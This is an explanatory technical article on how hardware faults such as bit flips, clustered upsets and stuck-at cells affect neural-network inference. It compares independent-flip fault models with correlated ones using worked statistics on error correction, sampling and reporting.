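# Structured hardware faults and neural-network reliability: clustered, correlated and stuck-at faults compared with independent bit flips

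## Fault models and why independent bit flips became the default

A neural network running on a chip stores a large set of numbers, called weights, and uses them in a long series of multiplications and additions. The chip's memory and arithmetic circuits sometimes fail. Radiation can change the charge in a memory cell, a wire can wear out, or a transistor can switch too slowly at low voltage. Research on neural-network reliability measures how often such failures change a network's output.

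Natural hardware faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them deliberately, usually in software, and measure the effects. This is called fault injection. Every injection experiment needs a fault model, which specifies which bits or values go wrong, where, how often and for how long. The most common model assumes that each bit flips independently of the others. Structured fault models don't assume independence, because real faults often corrupt neighbouring bits, whole rows of memory, or the output of the same circuit each time the chip uses it. A published reliability figure is trustworthy only to the extent that it stays the same under both kinds of model.

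### From a fault to a wrong classification

Suppose a particle strikes a memory cell that holds one bit of a weight in an image classifier, and the bit changes from 0 to 1. The strike is a fault, meaning a physical defect or disturbance in the hardware. The next read returns the wrong weight, and that wrong value is an error. This fault is transient because it happened once and the cell will work normally after the next write. An intermittent fault recurs under some conditions, such as heat, and a permanent fault is always present. For example, a stuck-at fault fixes a cell at 0 or 1 regardless of the value it should hold.

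Engineers call it masking when a bit flip in a weight does not affect the network's prediction. This may happen for several reasons. If the flipped bit is a low-order one, the weight barely changes and the classifier ranks the same label first. If the weight is multiplied by an input of zero, the product is zero with or without the flip. Many networks also pass each neuron's sum through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a flip makes the sum large and negative, the ReLU limits the error by setting the neuron's output to zero, but it passes a large positive sum through unchanged.

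When an error survives, the program can still finish normally and deliver wrong numbers without warning, which is called silent data corruption (SDC). Only some SDCs matter to the user of a classifier. A shift from 91% "cat" to 88% "cat" corrupts the output but leaves the decision right, while a change in the top label to "dog" is a critical error. The system may instead detect the error. Many memories carry an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits used to detect some errors and correct others. The common SEC-DED type corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two. It would correct one flip in our weight on the next read, whereas two flips in the same word would produce a detected unrecoverable error (DUE), which often ends in a crash.

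### What one flip does to a number

The size of an error depends on the number format and on the position of the bit. BF16, a 16-bit format in wide use for AI, has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode an integer $e$, and seven mantissa bits $m$:

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

The weight 0.5 has $s=0$, $e=126$ and an all-zero mantissa. INT8 stores each weight as an integer from −128 to 127, with a shared scale. If the scale covers the range from −1 to 1, INT8 stores 0.5 as 64. The table shows the result of flipping a single bit in each format.

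| Format | Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | sign | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| BF16 | top exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| BF16 | second exponent bit (1 to 0) | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | about 0.5 |
| BF16 | lowest exponent bit (0 to 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| BF16 | top mantissa bit | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| BF16 | lowest mantissa bit | 0.5039 | 0.0039 |
| INT8 | top bit | −0.5 | 1.0 |
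| INT8 | second bit | 0 | 0.5 |
| INT8 | lowest bit | 0.5078 | 0.0078 |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) derives general bounds for bit flips in BF16. A sign flip changes $x$ by exactly $2|x|$, and a single mantissa flip changes it by at most $|x|/2$. Flipping exponent bit $k$, counted from zero at the low end, multiplies the value by $2^{2^k}$ if the bit goes from 0 to 1 and divides it by the same factor if it goes from 1 to 0. Division moves the value towards zero, so the error is never larger than $|x|$, but multiplication has no such limit. The top exponent bit is 0 in any BF16 number smaller than 2 in magnitude, so a flip there is always from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction. Trained weights cluster near zero, so nearly every weight has one such bit and fifteen others whose flips do much less harm.

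Measurements are consistent with the arithmetic. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports 2,400 trials on the language model Qwen3-8B, covering all 16 bit positions. At every position except the top exponent bit, the generated text stayed close in meaning to the fault-free text, averaging at least 0.93 on BERTScore, a similarity measure that gives identical texts a score of 1. The flips were in values that the model caches while reading a prompt, so the exact scores may not hold for weights.

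INT8 has no exponent, so no bit position is catastrophic. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, note that flipping the top bit changes a value by the full bound of its range, flipping the next bit changes it by half as much, and so on. They use the difference between formats to reconcile two published results. In one, accuracy dropped sharply when one bit in ten million was wrong; in the other, it began to decline only above one in a hundred thousand. They argue that both experiments were correct and that the hundredfold gap came mainly from how each one quantized its numbers.

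### The independent model and its single-flip version

Suppose a network's parameters occupy $N$ bits. The independent bit-flip model assumes that each bit flips with probability $p$, regardless of which other bits flip. This probability is the bit error rate (BER), the expected fraction of wrong bits. The number of flips follows a binomial distribution with mean $Np$. Two given bits both flip with probability $p^2$, however far apart they are on the chip.

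Many studies use a simpler procedure. They pick one bit at random, flip it, run the network, restore the bit and start again. This gives a conditional quantity, the probability $c$ that a flip causes a failure given that exactly one flip has occurred. It contains no fault rate at all. If flips are rare enough that $Np$ is far below 1, the two versions connect through

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \approx N\,p\,c .$$

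Once several flips are likely in the same run, the approximation breaks down, because their effects can combine.

The same bit error rate (BER) produces more flips in a larger network. Ko and colleagues injected random flips into the weights and activations (the intermediate values) of three BF16 networks, with 100 trials per rate. The image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to a BER of 10⁻⁹, collapsed in scattered trials at 10⁻⁸ and failed in most at 10⁻⁷. The language model Llama-3.1-8B had already degraded at 10⁻¹⁰ and fell to chance by 10⁻⁹. Ko and colleagues suggest that the transformer design amplifies errors, but size probably explains much of the gap. Each weight has one top exponent bit, so the expected number of flips in such bits is the number of weights times the BER. For Llama's 8 billion weights, that is 0.8 flips at 10⁻¹⁰ and 8 at 10⁻⁹. For ResNet-50's roughly 26 million,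 it is 0.26 at 10⁻⁸ and 2.6 at 10⁻⁷. Both networks therefore start to collapse at around one expected flip in a top exponent bit. This count ignores the activations and doesn't rule out an additional effect of architecture.

### Why the model spread

The independent model needs no information about the chip. A researcher can apply it through software injection to any network in PyTorch, a standard neural-network framework, by changing a number in memory and running the model as usual. This works even before the accelerator has been built. Radiation-beam tests, by contrast, require an irradiation facility and the finished device. Simulating the circuit, either from its logic gates or from the slightly more abstract register-transfer description (RTL), requires the chip's design files, which manufacturers rarely publish, and is very slow for a chip with billions of transistors.

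Researchers also lacked an agreed replacement. In *One Bit is (Not) Enough* (2017), Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson called the single bit flip a popular engineering approximation. They wrote that there was no accepted mapping from physical transient faults to their effects in software, and that a representative one might not exist. Researchers with no grounds to prefer any location would naturally choose a model in which flips are equally likely everywhere.

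Independence also makes the mathematics tractable. *Model Driven Analysis of Faulty IEEE-754 Scalars*, a study of numerical algorithms, adopts the assumption of random flips from earlier work and derives an analytic model of the error in a floating-point number. In this model, scaling both vectors in a dot product to unit length minimizes the probability that a single flip causes a large error. Huang, Xue and colleagues treat the error in each neuron as a sum of many random contributions, which is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. They use this approximation to speed up fault simulation almost a hundredfold.

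### A closed-form result and its limits

*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem that is the clearest example of what assuming independence makes possible. The setting is a neuron that computes $y=\sum_i w_i x_i$ from inputs $x_i$ and $B$-bit integer weights $w_i$. In the usual two's-complement encoding, the bits have place values $V_k$ of 1, 2, 4 and so on, except the top bit, which counts as $-2^{B-1}$.

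If bit $k$ has place value $V_k$ and holds $b_k$, flipping it changes the weight $w$ by $(1-2b_k)V_k$. Each bit flips with probability $p$, so it contributes $p(1-2b_k)V_k$ to the average error. The place values sum to −1 and the terms $b_kV_k$ sum to $w$, so the average weight error is $-p(1+2w)$.

The spread around that average comes next. One bit contributes a variance of $p(1-p)V_k^2$. Because the bits flip independently, their variances simply add, and the squares of the place values sum to $(4^B-1)/3$. The weights are independent of one another as well, so the same addition works across the neuron, with each weight's variance multiplied by $x_i^2$. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean:

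$$E[(y'-y)^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^B-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2w_i)\Big)^2 .$$

For 8-bit weights, the factor $(4^B-1)/3$ is 21,845, and the top bit contributes 16,384, or three quarters. With 1,000 inputs equal to 1, weights equal to 10, and $p=10^{-6}$, the variance term is about 21.8 and the squared-mean term about 0.0004. At realistic error rates, nearly all of the estimate therefore comes from the variance term, which depends on the flips being independent. Correlated flips would leave the average error unchanged but add covariances to the variance.

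Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision favours resilience, but the robust advantage is that of integers over floating point. In integer units, the formula does give a 4-bit weight a far smaller factor, 85. But a designer who moves from 8 bits to 4 normally keeps the same real-valued range, which makes each step 16 times larger. The variance per weight is then almost identical at both precisions, about $\tfrac{4}{3}p$ times the squared bound.

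The same decomposition holds for floating-point weights, but the exponent terms dominate it. A BF16 weight of 0.5 at $p=10^{-9}$ has an expected squared error of roughly $3\times10^{67}$, almost entirely from an event with a one-in-a-billion chance. No observed run would have an error near that average. Bacellar and colleagues also exclude infinities and invalid values from the calculation, because including them would leave the average undefined.

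They describe the independent model as "a first-order abstraction of random silent data corruption" and think it fits best where upsets are isolated, or where the chip's layout scatters a local fault across unrelated parameters, as interleaving does by placing the bits of one word physically apart. For stuck-at cells, failed word lines, bursts and multi-bit upsets, they expect covariance terms and a higher probability of distortion across a whole layer, and they warn against reading their numbers as exact predictions. They argue that their qualitative ranking of designs should still hold if faults stay local and bounded, but leave testing this with structured faults to later work.

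### How many injections are enough

Even single flips are too numerous to try one by one. ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights in 32-bit format, has over 17 million possible stuck-at faults in its weights. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, showed how to treat an injection campaign as an opinion poll, with a random sample of faults and a stated margin of error. If $F$ is the number of possible faults, $\varepsilon$ the margin, $t$ a constant set by the confidence level and $q$ the assumed probability that a fault causes a failure, the required sample is

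$$n = \frac{F}{1+\varepsilon^2\,\dfrac{F-1}{t^2\,q(1-q)}} .$$

Setting $q=0.5$ is the cautious choice because it makes $n$ largest. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $t=1.96$. When $F$ is very large, the formula reduces to $t^2q(1-q)/\varepsilon^2 = 3.8416\times0.25/0.0001$, or 9,604 trials. For ResNet-20, which has 17 million possible faults, the full formula gives 9,599. The number of trials hardly grows with the size of the network, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

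*Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) lists the formula's conditions: each trial has two possible outcomes, the trials are independent, their number is fixed, and each has the same probability of failure. A flip in a top exponent bit and a flip in a low mantissa bit clearly have different probabilities of failure, so a sample drawn from the whole network can estimate its overall failure rate but can't rank its layers or bits. Ruospo and colleagues checked this against an exhaustive campaign on ResNet-20 that took about 37 days. A network-wide sample of 16,625 faults, sized for 99% confidence, included only 27 in the first layer, and the average margin of error per layer was 1.57 percentage points instead of the intended 1. When they sampled each bit position in each layer separately, and used fewer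 trials for positions that barely alter a weight, 207,837 injections reduced the average margin to 0.08 points.

Such a margin covers only sampling error, which is how far the sample's estimate may be from the result of an exhaustive campaign under the same fault model. If real faults occur in clusters but the list of possible faults contains only single bits, more trials will narrow the interval around the wrong value. Clustering also changes what counts as an independent trial.

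Recent work continues to refine the estimate while keeping the same list of possible faults. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, observe that the harm from a flip depends on the value it hits as well as on the bit position. They group each layer's values into intervals that respond similarly to flips, and sample most heavily where the outcome is hardest to predict. On the activations of ResNet8, a small classifier, their method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier statistical method. An exhaustive test of 9.4 million injections confirmed that the estimates stayed within the one-point error target.

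All of these injections are single, independent flips in 32-bit numbers. Bires and colleagues chose this fault model because it gives them a population of faults that they can describe completely and, for a small network, test exhaustively. The methods they compare against also use it, so using the same model keeps the comparison fair. They acknowledge that real faults may be multi-bit or correlated in space and time, but leave these out because modelling them accurately would require detailed hardware characterization. These reasons are sound for a paper about sampling efficiency, but they also show why the default persists, since each new method has to use its predecessors' fault model to show an improvement over them.

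Studies of language models follow the same practice. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) tested three models on thirteen tasks, injecting one fault per trial. Some studies add a few clustered faults. *UniCASE* (2026), which proposes a protected 16-bit number format, reports a baseline with only isolated flips and further experiments in which about 97% of the faults are isolated flips, 2% are adjacent pairs and about 1% are adjacent triples.

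### The best defence of the single flip

Convenience would not justify the single-bit model if multi-bit errors gave very different results. Sangchoolie and colleagues tested this on ordinary software, and their study is still the strongest case for the simple model. They took 15 programs, including a sorting routine, an image smoother, a Fourier transform and a checksum, and corrupted the registers (the small stores inside a processor) that the programs' instructions use. Some runs received a single flip. Others received several, with the maximum set between 2 and 30, either in one register or spread over instructions up to 1,000 steps apart. They ran each program 10,000 times in each of 182 configurations, for a total of 27.3 million experiments.

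In 92% of the campaigns, the single flip produced at least as high a percentage of SDCs as multiple flips did. In the other 8%, multiple flips produced more, and three flips were usually enough to reach the highest percentage. In an extended version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors*, Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson (2020) report that only about 2% of multi-bit campaigns exceeded their single-bit counterparts by more than five percentage points, and conclude that flipping one bit is often enough.

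The average combines two injection methods that gave different results. When the flips hit registers just before an instruction read them, the single flip was pessimistic or within one point of the worst case for 13 of the 15 programs. When they hit just after an instruction wrote a result, which imitates a fault in the arithmetic, the single flip was pessimistic for only about half the programs and understated the worst case by 2 to 17 points for the rest.

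Whether the finding transfers depends on why extra flips usually helped. Ordinary programs fill many registers with memory addresses. A corrupted address tends to point outside the program's memory, which makes the processor raise an exception and crashes the program. Each additional flip is another chance to hit an address and turn what would have been a silent data corruption (SDC) into a detected failure. In about three quarters of all the experiments, the program crashed before all the planned flips were injected. Multiple flips clearly produced more SDCs in the programs that crashed least under single flips, which were a set of mathematical calculations and the checksum.

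Neural-network inference probably resembles those exceptions. Most of its stored bits are weights and activations, which the hardware multiplies and adds but doesn't use as addresses. A weight of 10³⁸ normally goes undetected, and even an infinity usually propagates through the following layers. Without crashes to remove the worst runs, a second flip mainly adds another chance of harm. The 15 programs included no neural network, so this is an inference from the mechanism.

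The outcome measure also differs. Sangchoolie and colleagues counted any output that differed by even one bit as an SDC, so once one flip has corrupted a run, more flips cannot make the result count as worse. A classifier can keep its top label after one modest error but lose it after ten such errors in the same layer, so the number and arrangement of errors can matter more.

Their experiments also left out faults in memory, where a neural network's weights are stored, on the grounds that ECC handles one or two flips per word. They named multi-bit memory faults as future work. When they injected multiple flips, they chose the bits at random, within a time window based on how many instructions an ordinary processor handles at once. A graphics processor or AI accelerator uses one circuit for many values, so a single defect, such as a broken multiplier that corrupts every result it computes,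 can leave a regular pattern across an output. Injecting thirty random flips into a sorting program does not test for this. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults during language-model training, notes that a hardware fault "need not manifest as a single independent bit flip" by the time it reaches software.

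## What correlation does to a reliability estimate

Two fault models can have the same bit error rate (BER) but give different failure rates for the same network. The BER sets only the expected number of wrong bits, not whether they appear one at a time or together, in one weight or in many, or on every chip or only a few.

### The same number of wrong bits in fewer events

As an illustration, take a network whose weights occupy 8 billion bits, or one gigabyte, at a BER of $p=10^{-10}$. The expected number of wrong bits is 0.8. If bits flip independently, the chance of at least one flip is $1-e^{-0.8}$, or 55%. Now suppose that flips always come in groups of $m=4$. Keeping the BER the same requires a quarter as many events, 0.2 on average, and the chance of at least one event drops to 18%. In general,

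$$\Pr(\text{at least one event}) = 1-e^{-Np/m}.$$

Grouping bit flips makes faults rarer but larger. Among memories with at least one wrong bit, the average number of wrong bits is 1.45 when flips are independent and 4.4 when they occur in groups of four.

Whether grouping makes the network fail more or less often depends on $c_m$, the probability that one event of $m$ bits causes a failure. The expected number of failure-causing events is $Npc_m/m$ for groups and $Npc_1$ for single flips, so grouping raises the failure probability only if $c_m$ exceeds $m c_1$. A group of four, for example, must be more than four times as likely to cause a failure as a single flip. If each flip in the group independently causes a failure with probability $c_1$, then $c_m = 1-(1-c_1)^m$, which never exceeds $m c_1$. With $c_1=0.5$, grouping in fours roughly halves the failure probability, from 33% to 17%,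 because many of the extra flips hit a network that has already failed. With $c_1=0.001$, grouping makes almost no difference. Grouping does harm when flips reinforce one another, for example when a layer can tolerate one modest error but not four.

The failure probability also depends on the direction in which flips are grouped. One gigabyte holds 500 million weights in BF16, each with one top exponent bit, the most dangerous position. Suppose the network fails exactly when at least one of these bits flips. Independent flips then give a failure probability of 4.9%. Groups of four neighbouring bits give the same 4.9%, because top exponent bits lie 16 positions apart, so no group can contain two. If each group instead consists of the same bit position in four different weights, as could happen along a column of a memory array, the top exponent bits flip four at a time and the probability falls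 to 1.2%.

This suggests that clusters confined to one floating-point value should have little effect at a fixed BER. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) supports this with injections of two and three adjacent flips. The outcome depended mostly on the highest corrupted bit and was much the same as if that bit had flipped alone. In the 16-bit format FP16, any one of six low-order bits could flip without harm, and each additional adjacent flip reduced that safe region by at most one bit.

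Many published comparisons don't hold the BER fixed. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li flipped two random bits in the same weight of the language model Phi and measured an average accuracy of 61.92 over 13 benchmarks, compared with 63.97 for one flip. The double-flip trials contained twice as many wrong bits. At a fixed BER, pairs would occur half as often as single flips, so they would do more harm overall only if each pair lowered accuracy more than twice as much as a single flip. With these scores, that would be true only if the fault-free average were below about 66.

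In *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrupted the same number of bits, 100, in every trial. The bits were in the running memory of an INT8 image classifier built for a satellite. Accuracy fell by 31.3% to 56.2% with isolated upsets, and by 47.8% to 96.1% when the 100 bits included multi-cell upsets. Grouping was therefore worse in this experiment, but because every trial had 100 wrong bits, the comparison leaves out an offsetting benefit of grouped faults, which is that they leave more devices with no faults. A simpler injector, which flipped random bits in the model without simulating the memory hardware, reduced accuracy by only 0.9% to 1.4%. Where flips could land therefore affected the estimate more than grouping did.

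Real clusters vary in size, so a given size's share of strikes can differ from its share of wrong bits, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) simulates particle strikes that flip $m$ adjacent bits with probability proportional to $m^{-2.2}$, up to 256 bits. Single-bit strikes make up 67% of strikes but only 25% of flipped bits, so three quarters of the wrong bits are in clusters even though most upsets are single-bit. Strikes of eight bits or more make up 5% of strikes and 43% of flipped bits. The mean cluster size is 2.65 bits and the standard deviation is 7.97, so a flipped bit picked at random belongs to a cluster of about 27 bits on average. The variance in the number of wrong bits is also about 27 times what independent flips would give at the same BER.

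### Covariance in a neuron's output

A neuron that computes $y=\sum_i w_i x_i$ has an output error of $\Delta y=\sum_i x_i\,\Delta w_i$, where $\Delta w_i$ is the error in weight $i$. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta y)=\sum_i x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta w_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}x_i x_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta w_i,\Delta w_j).$$

The closed-form theorem of Bacellar and colleagues contains only the sum of the variances, because independence makes every covariance zero. With $n$ weights there are $n$ variances but $n(n-1)$ covariances, so even weak correlations can add more to the total than the variances do. If all the contributions $x_i\Delta w_i$ have the same variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, the total variance is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be under independence. For 1,000 weights and a correlation of 0.01, that factor is about 11.

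Now compare $n$ weights that flip independently with $n$ weights that flip together. Let $a_i$ be the signed amount that a flip in weight $i$ adds to the output, and let each weight flip with probability $p$ in both cases. The mean squared errors are

$$E_{\text{independent}}=p(1-p)\sum_i a_i^2+p^2\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2,\qquad E_{\text{together}}=p\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)^2 .$$

Suppose every $a_i$ has size $a$. If the signs are random, the cross terms in $(\sum_i a_i)^2$ average to zero, leaving $na^2$. Both expressions then equal $pna^2$, so correlation does not change the mean squared error. If the signs all agree, $(\sum_i a_i)^2$ is $n^2a^2$, and the error for joint flips is larger by a factor of $n/(1-p+np)$, which is close to $n$ when $np$ is far below 1. If the contributions cancel exactly, flipping all the weights together produces no error.

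The table gives an illustration with $n=100$, $p=10^{-6}$ and $a=1$.

| How the weights flip | Signs of the contributions | Chance of an event | Typical error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | random or equal | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Together | random | 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Together | equal | 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 10⁻² |

With random signs, the averages are equal but the tails are very different. An output error of 10 or more has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ when the weights flip together, but below 10⁻⁴⁶ when they flip independently, because it then needs at least ten flips at once. A classifier that tolerates errors of up to 5 would practically never fail under the independent model, but would fail in most joint events.

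Another reason variance is a poor guide to damage is that severity can depend on which bits are wrong as well as on the size of the noise. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* compares several kinds of noise at identical variance, and in its tests bit flips were 28 to 40 decibels worse than Gaussian noise.

Correlation between bits of the same weight can reduce the error. In two's-complement INT8, the top bit counts as −128 and the next bit as 64. These two bits are equal in any weight from −64 to 63. Flipping the top bit of a positive weight in this range lowers it by 128, and flipping the next bit raises it by 64, so flipping both lowers it by only 64. If the two flips are separate events, each with probability $p$, together they contribute $p(128^2+64^2)=20{,}480p$ to the mean squared error, while one joint event with probability $p$ contributes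 $p\times64^2=4{,}096p$. At the same BER, pairing these flips therefore reduces the mean squared error by a factor of five.

The effect on later layers is less obvious. *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks* assumes that errors are independent and identically distributed, and Huang, Xue and colleagues use this to add variances within a layer and treat each neuron's error as normal. Correlated errors invalidate that addition. Their rule for passing errors to the next layer is less sensitive to correlation. If the next layer's weights are independent of the errors and average zero, the cross terms cancel on average, leaving only the total squared error. But grouped faults produce rare, large errors, so the error distribution over many devices is still far from normal. Trained weights are also not random, and some neurons will respond strongly to a particular pattern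 of errors.

### Why error correction depends so heavily on clustering

SEC-DED can correct only one wrong bit per word, so its failure rate depends on how often two errors occur in the same word. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) gives the standard approximation for the probability of $k$ independent errors in a $b$-bit word, $(pb)^k/k!$, where $p$ is the per-bit error probability and $pb$ is small. For example, the probability of two independent flips in a 64-bit word is about $2\times10^{-15}$ when $p=10^{-9}$.

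Suppose instead that 1% of events flip two bits of the same word, at the same BER. The expected number of flips per word is $64\times10^{-9}$, so the probability of a double error is near $6\times10^{-10}$, about 300,000 times the independent figure. A one-gigabyte memory contains 125 million words. About one memory in four million would contain an uncorrectable word under the independent model, compared with about one in thirteen with 1% doubles. SEC-DED detects double errors but doesn't correct them, so a study that counted only silent corruption would miss most of the change.

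When $p$ falls tenfold, accidental pairs of independent flips become a hundred times rarer, but doubles caused by one event become only ten times rarer. With 1% doubles, accidental pairs are the more common cause of failure only when $p$ exceeds about $3\times10^{-4}$. Clustering therefore matters most in memories with few errors. Chips that run at very low voltage to save energy can have so many errors that SEC-DED is inadequate even without clusters. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, calculate that at $p=1\%$ a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing two or more independent errors.

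Many systems scrub their memory, which means that they read every word at regular intervals and correct any single error before another joins it. *Reliability Analysis of Fault Tolerant Memory Systems* (2023) models this process by treating words as statistically independent and counting a failure whenever two errors coexist in one word. Its formula for the arrival of a second error is based on the individual rates of the remaining bits. Zebrev, Galimov and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Cell Upset Partitioning for Simulation of Soft Error Rates*, add failures from single events:

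$$R_{\text{fail}} = M\big[\beta\,R_{\geq1}+R_{\geq2}\big],\qquad \beta=\tfrac12(b-1)R_1t_s .$$

Here $M$ is the number of bits in the memory, $R_{\geq1}$ is the rate per bit of events that corrupt a word, $R_{\geq2}$ is the rate of those that corrupt at least two bits of one word, $R_1$ is the rate of single flips and $t_s$ is the time between scrubs. Scrubbing ten times as often makes $\beta$ ten times smaller but has no effect on $R_{\geq2}$. In the example with 1% doubles, the faster scrubbing would bring almost no improvement, whereas the independent model predicts a tenfold one.

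Interleaving reduces $R_{\geq2}$ because it assigns neighbouring cells to different words. Zebrev and colleagues assume for illustration that half of all two-cell upsets fall in one word. Even perfect scrubbing would then stop only the other half, along with all the single flips. If the interleaving distance exceeds the width of every cluster, no cluster can put two errors in one word, and the independent formula is again a reasonable approximation. The physical layout is therefore as important an input to the estimate as the BER.

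These differences can change which protection looks best. Ma and Bloom compared interleaved SEC-DED with a software method that estimates suspicious weights from the others in the same row. They measured how much corruption a network could accumulate before its prediction error rose by 5%. When 10% of strikes were multi-bit, their method tolerated 0.75 times as much corruption as SEC-DED. At 33%, the share they adopted for their main results, it tolerated 1.16 times as much, and at 40%, 1.31 times. Changing the maximum cluster size by a factor of 32 hardly affected the comparison. Their main reported advantage over ECC at that threshold therefore depends on the assumed proportion of multi-bit strikes.

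### Stuck cells and the data they hold

A transient flip always makes a bit wrong. A stuck cell makes it wrong only when the stored value should be different. If a cell has probability $f_0$ of being stuck at 0 and $f_1$ of being stuck at 1, its error probability is

$$\Pr(\text{error})=f_0\Pr(b=1)+f_1\Pr(b=0),$$

where $b$ is the bit that the cell should hold. When ones and zeros are equally common, half the faults have no effect. As an illustration, a stuck-at fault rate of $10^{-6}$ then produces a BER of $5\times10^{-7}$, and a study that replaced each stuck cell with a bit flip would inject twice as many errors as it should.

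That average is misleading for bits that nearly always have the same value. In trained BF16 weights, the top exponent bit is nearly always 0, so a cell stuck at 0 there is harmless in almost every weight, while a cell stuck at 1 is almost always catastrophic. Two chips with the same number of stuck cells and nearly the same BER can therefore have opposite outcomes depending on whether their cells tend to stick at 0 or at 1, which a random-flip model cannot represent.

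Some mitigation methods exploit the dependence on data. *FAQ* (2023) rounds each weight to the nearest value that its location can reproduce correctly. *CRAFT* (2023) swaps the upper and lower four bits of an 8-bit weight before storing it. In its worked example, a stuck cell in bit 5 would have changed the weight by 32, but after the swap, the bit assigned to that cell matches the stuck value, so there is no error. Both methods leave the faulty cell in place, so loading a new network or updating the weights can make a previously harmless fault harmful. Passing a test with one network therefore does not show that the chip is reliable with another.

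Stuck cells also produce errors that all have the same sign, the case in which correlation does the most damage. A bit flip can raise or lower an integer weight, depending on what the bit held, but a cell stuck at 1 in bit 5 can only add 32. *FAQ* points out that on-chip memory holds different weights at different times, so one stuck cell can corrupt several weights. Suppose 100 weights of one neuron pass through such a cell, with bit 5 equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every input is 1. About 50 weights increase by 32, so the neuron's sum rises by about 1,600. Fifty flips of the same bit in random directions would typically change the sum by $32\sqrt{50}$, or about 226, which is one-seventh as much.

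### Repeated runs on one faulty chip

Stutz and colleagues note that the pattern of low-voltage errors stays fixed for a given chip and voltage but usually differs between chips. Transient faults in weights can also persist across many inferences, since a device may load its weights once and then process thousands of inputs. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reproduces this persistence by keeping the same weight faults for a full pass over the test images. Running ten thousand images with one fault pattern gives a precise accuracy for that pattern, but it samples only one of the many possible patterns.

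The covariance calculation for a neuron also applies here. Suppose an experiment makes $k$ runs on each of $G$ chips, each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, and two runs on the same chip have correlation $\rho$. The sum for one chip contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$. The variance of the overall average is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{Gk}\,\big[1+(k-1)\rho\big].$$

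Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* uses it to calculate how many students to recruit when students are taught in groups, and reports that $\rho$ is mostly between 0 and 0.2 in practice. It is probably much higher for faulty chips, because a chip with a corrupted top exponent bit may misclassify nearly every image, while an intact chip misclassifies only a few.

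The standard sample-size formula requires about 9,600 independent trials for a margin of error of one percentage point, under the cautious assumption of a 50% failure rate. The table uses the same assumption and illustrative figures to show what happens if a researcher divides 9,600 runs among 96 chips, with 100 runs on each.

| Correlation between runs on one chip | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Margin of error |
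|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,600 | 1.0 point |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 462 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 100 | 96 | 10.0 points |

More runs per chip can't restore the lost precision, because the equivalent number of independent runs approaches $G/\rho$ as $k$ grows. For 96 chips with $\rho=0.2$, that limit is 480. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains, for medical surveys, that measuring more than one member of a cluster has no advantage when the members are identical. Researchers with a limited budget should therefore simulate more fault patterns, even if that means testing each on fewer images.

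Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to calculate the correct standard error without estimating $\rho$ separately. For every pair of outcomes within a cluster, the method multiplies their deviations from the overall average, then adds the products to the usual variance formula. Miller applied it to language-model tests in which several questions concern the same passage. On the reading test DROP, accounting for these clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. In a fault-injection study, outcomes that share a fault pattern would form a cluster.

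All this applies to claims about a population of chips. For the failure rate of one particular device, the right sample is repeated runs on that device with different inputs.

### Choosing what to report

Researchers usually plot mean accuracy against BER. Such a plot can miss the effect of grouped flips, as the one-gigabyte memory shows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each flipped bit lowers accuracy by one percentage point and that the losses add up. The table compares a large population of devices with single flips and one with flips in groups of four, both at a BER of 10⁻¹⁰.

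| Statistic across devices | Single flips | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Median loss | 1 point | 0 points |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Devices with any loss | 55% | 18% |
| Devices losing at least 4 points | 0.9% | 18% |
| Loss exceeded by at most 1% of devices | 3 points | 8 points |

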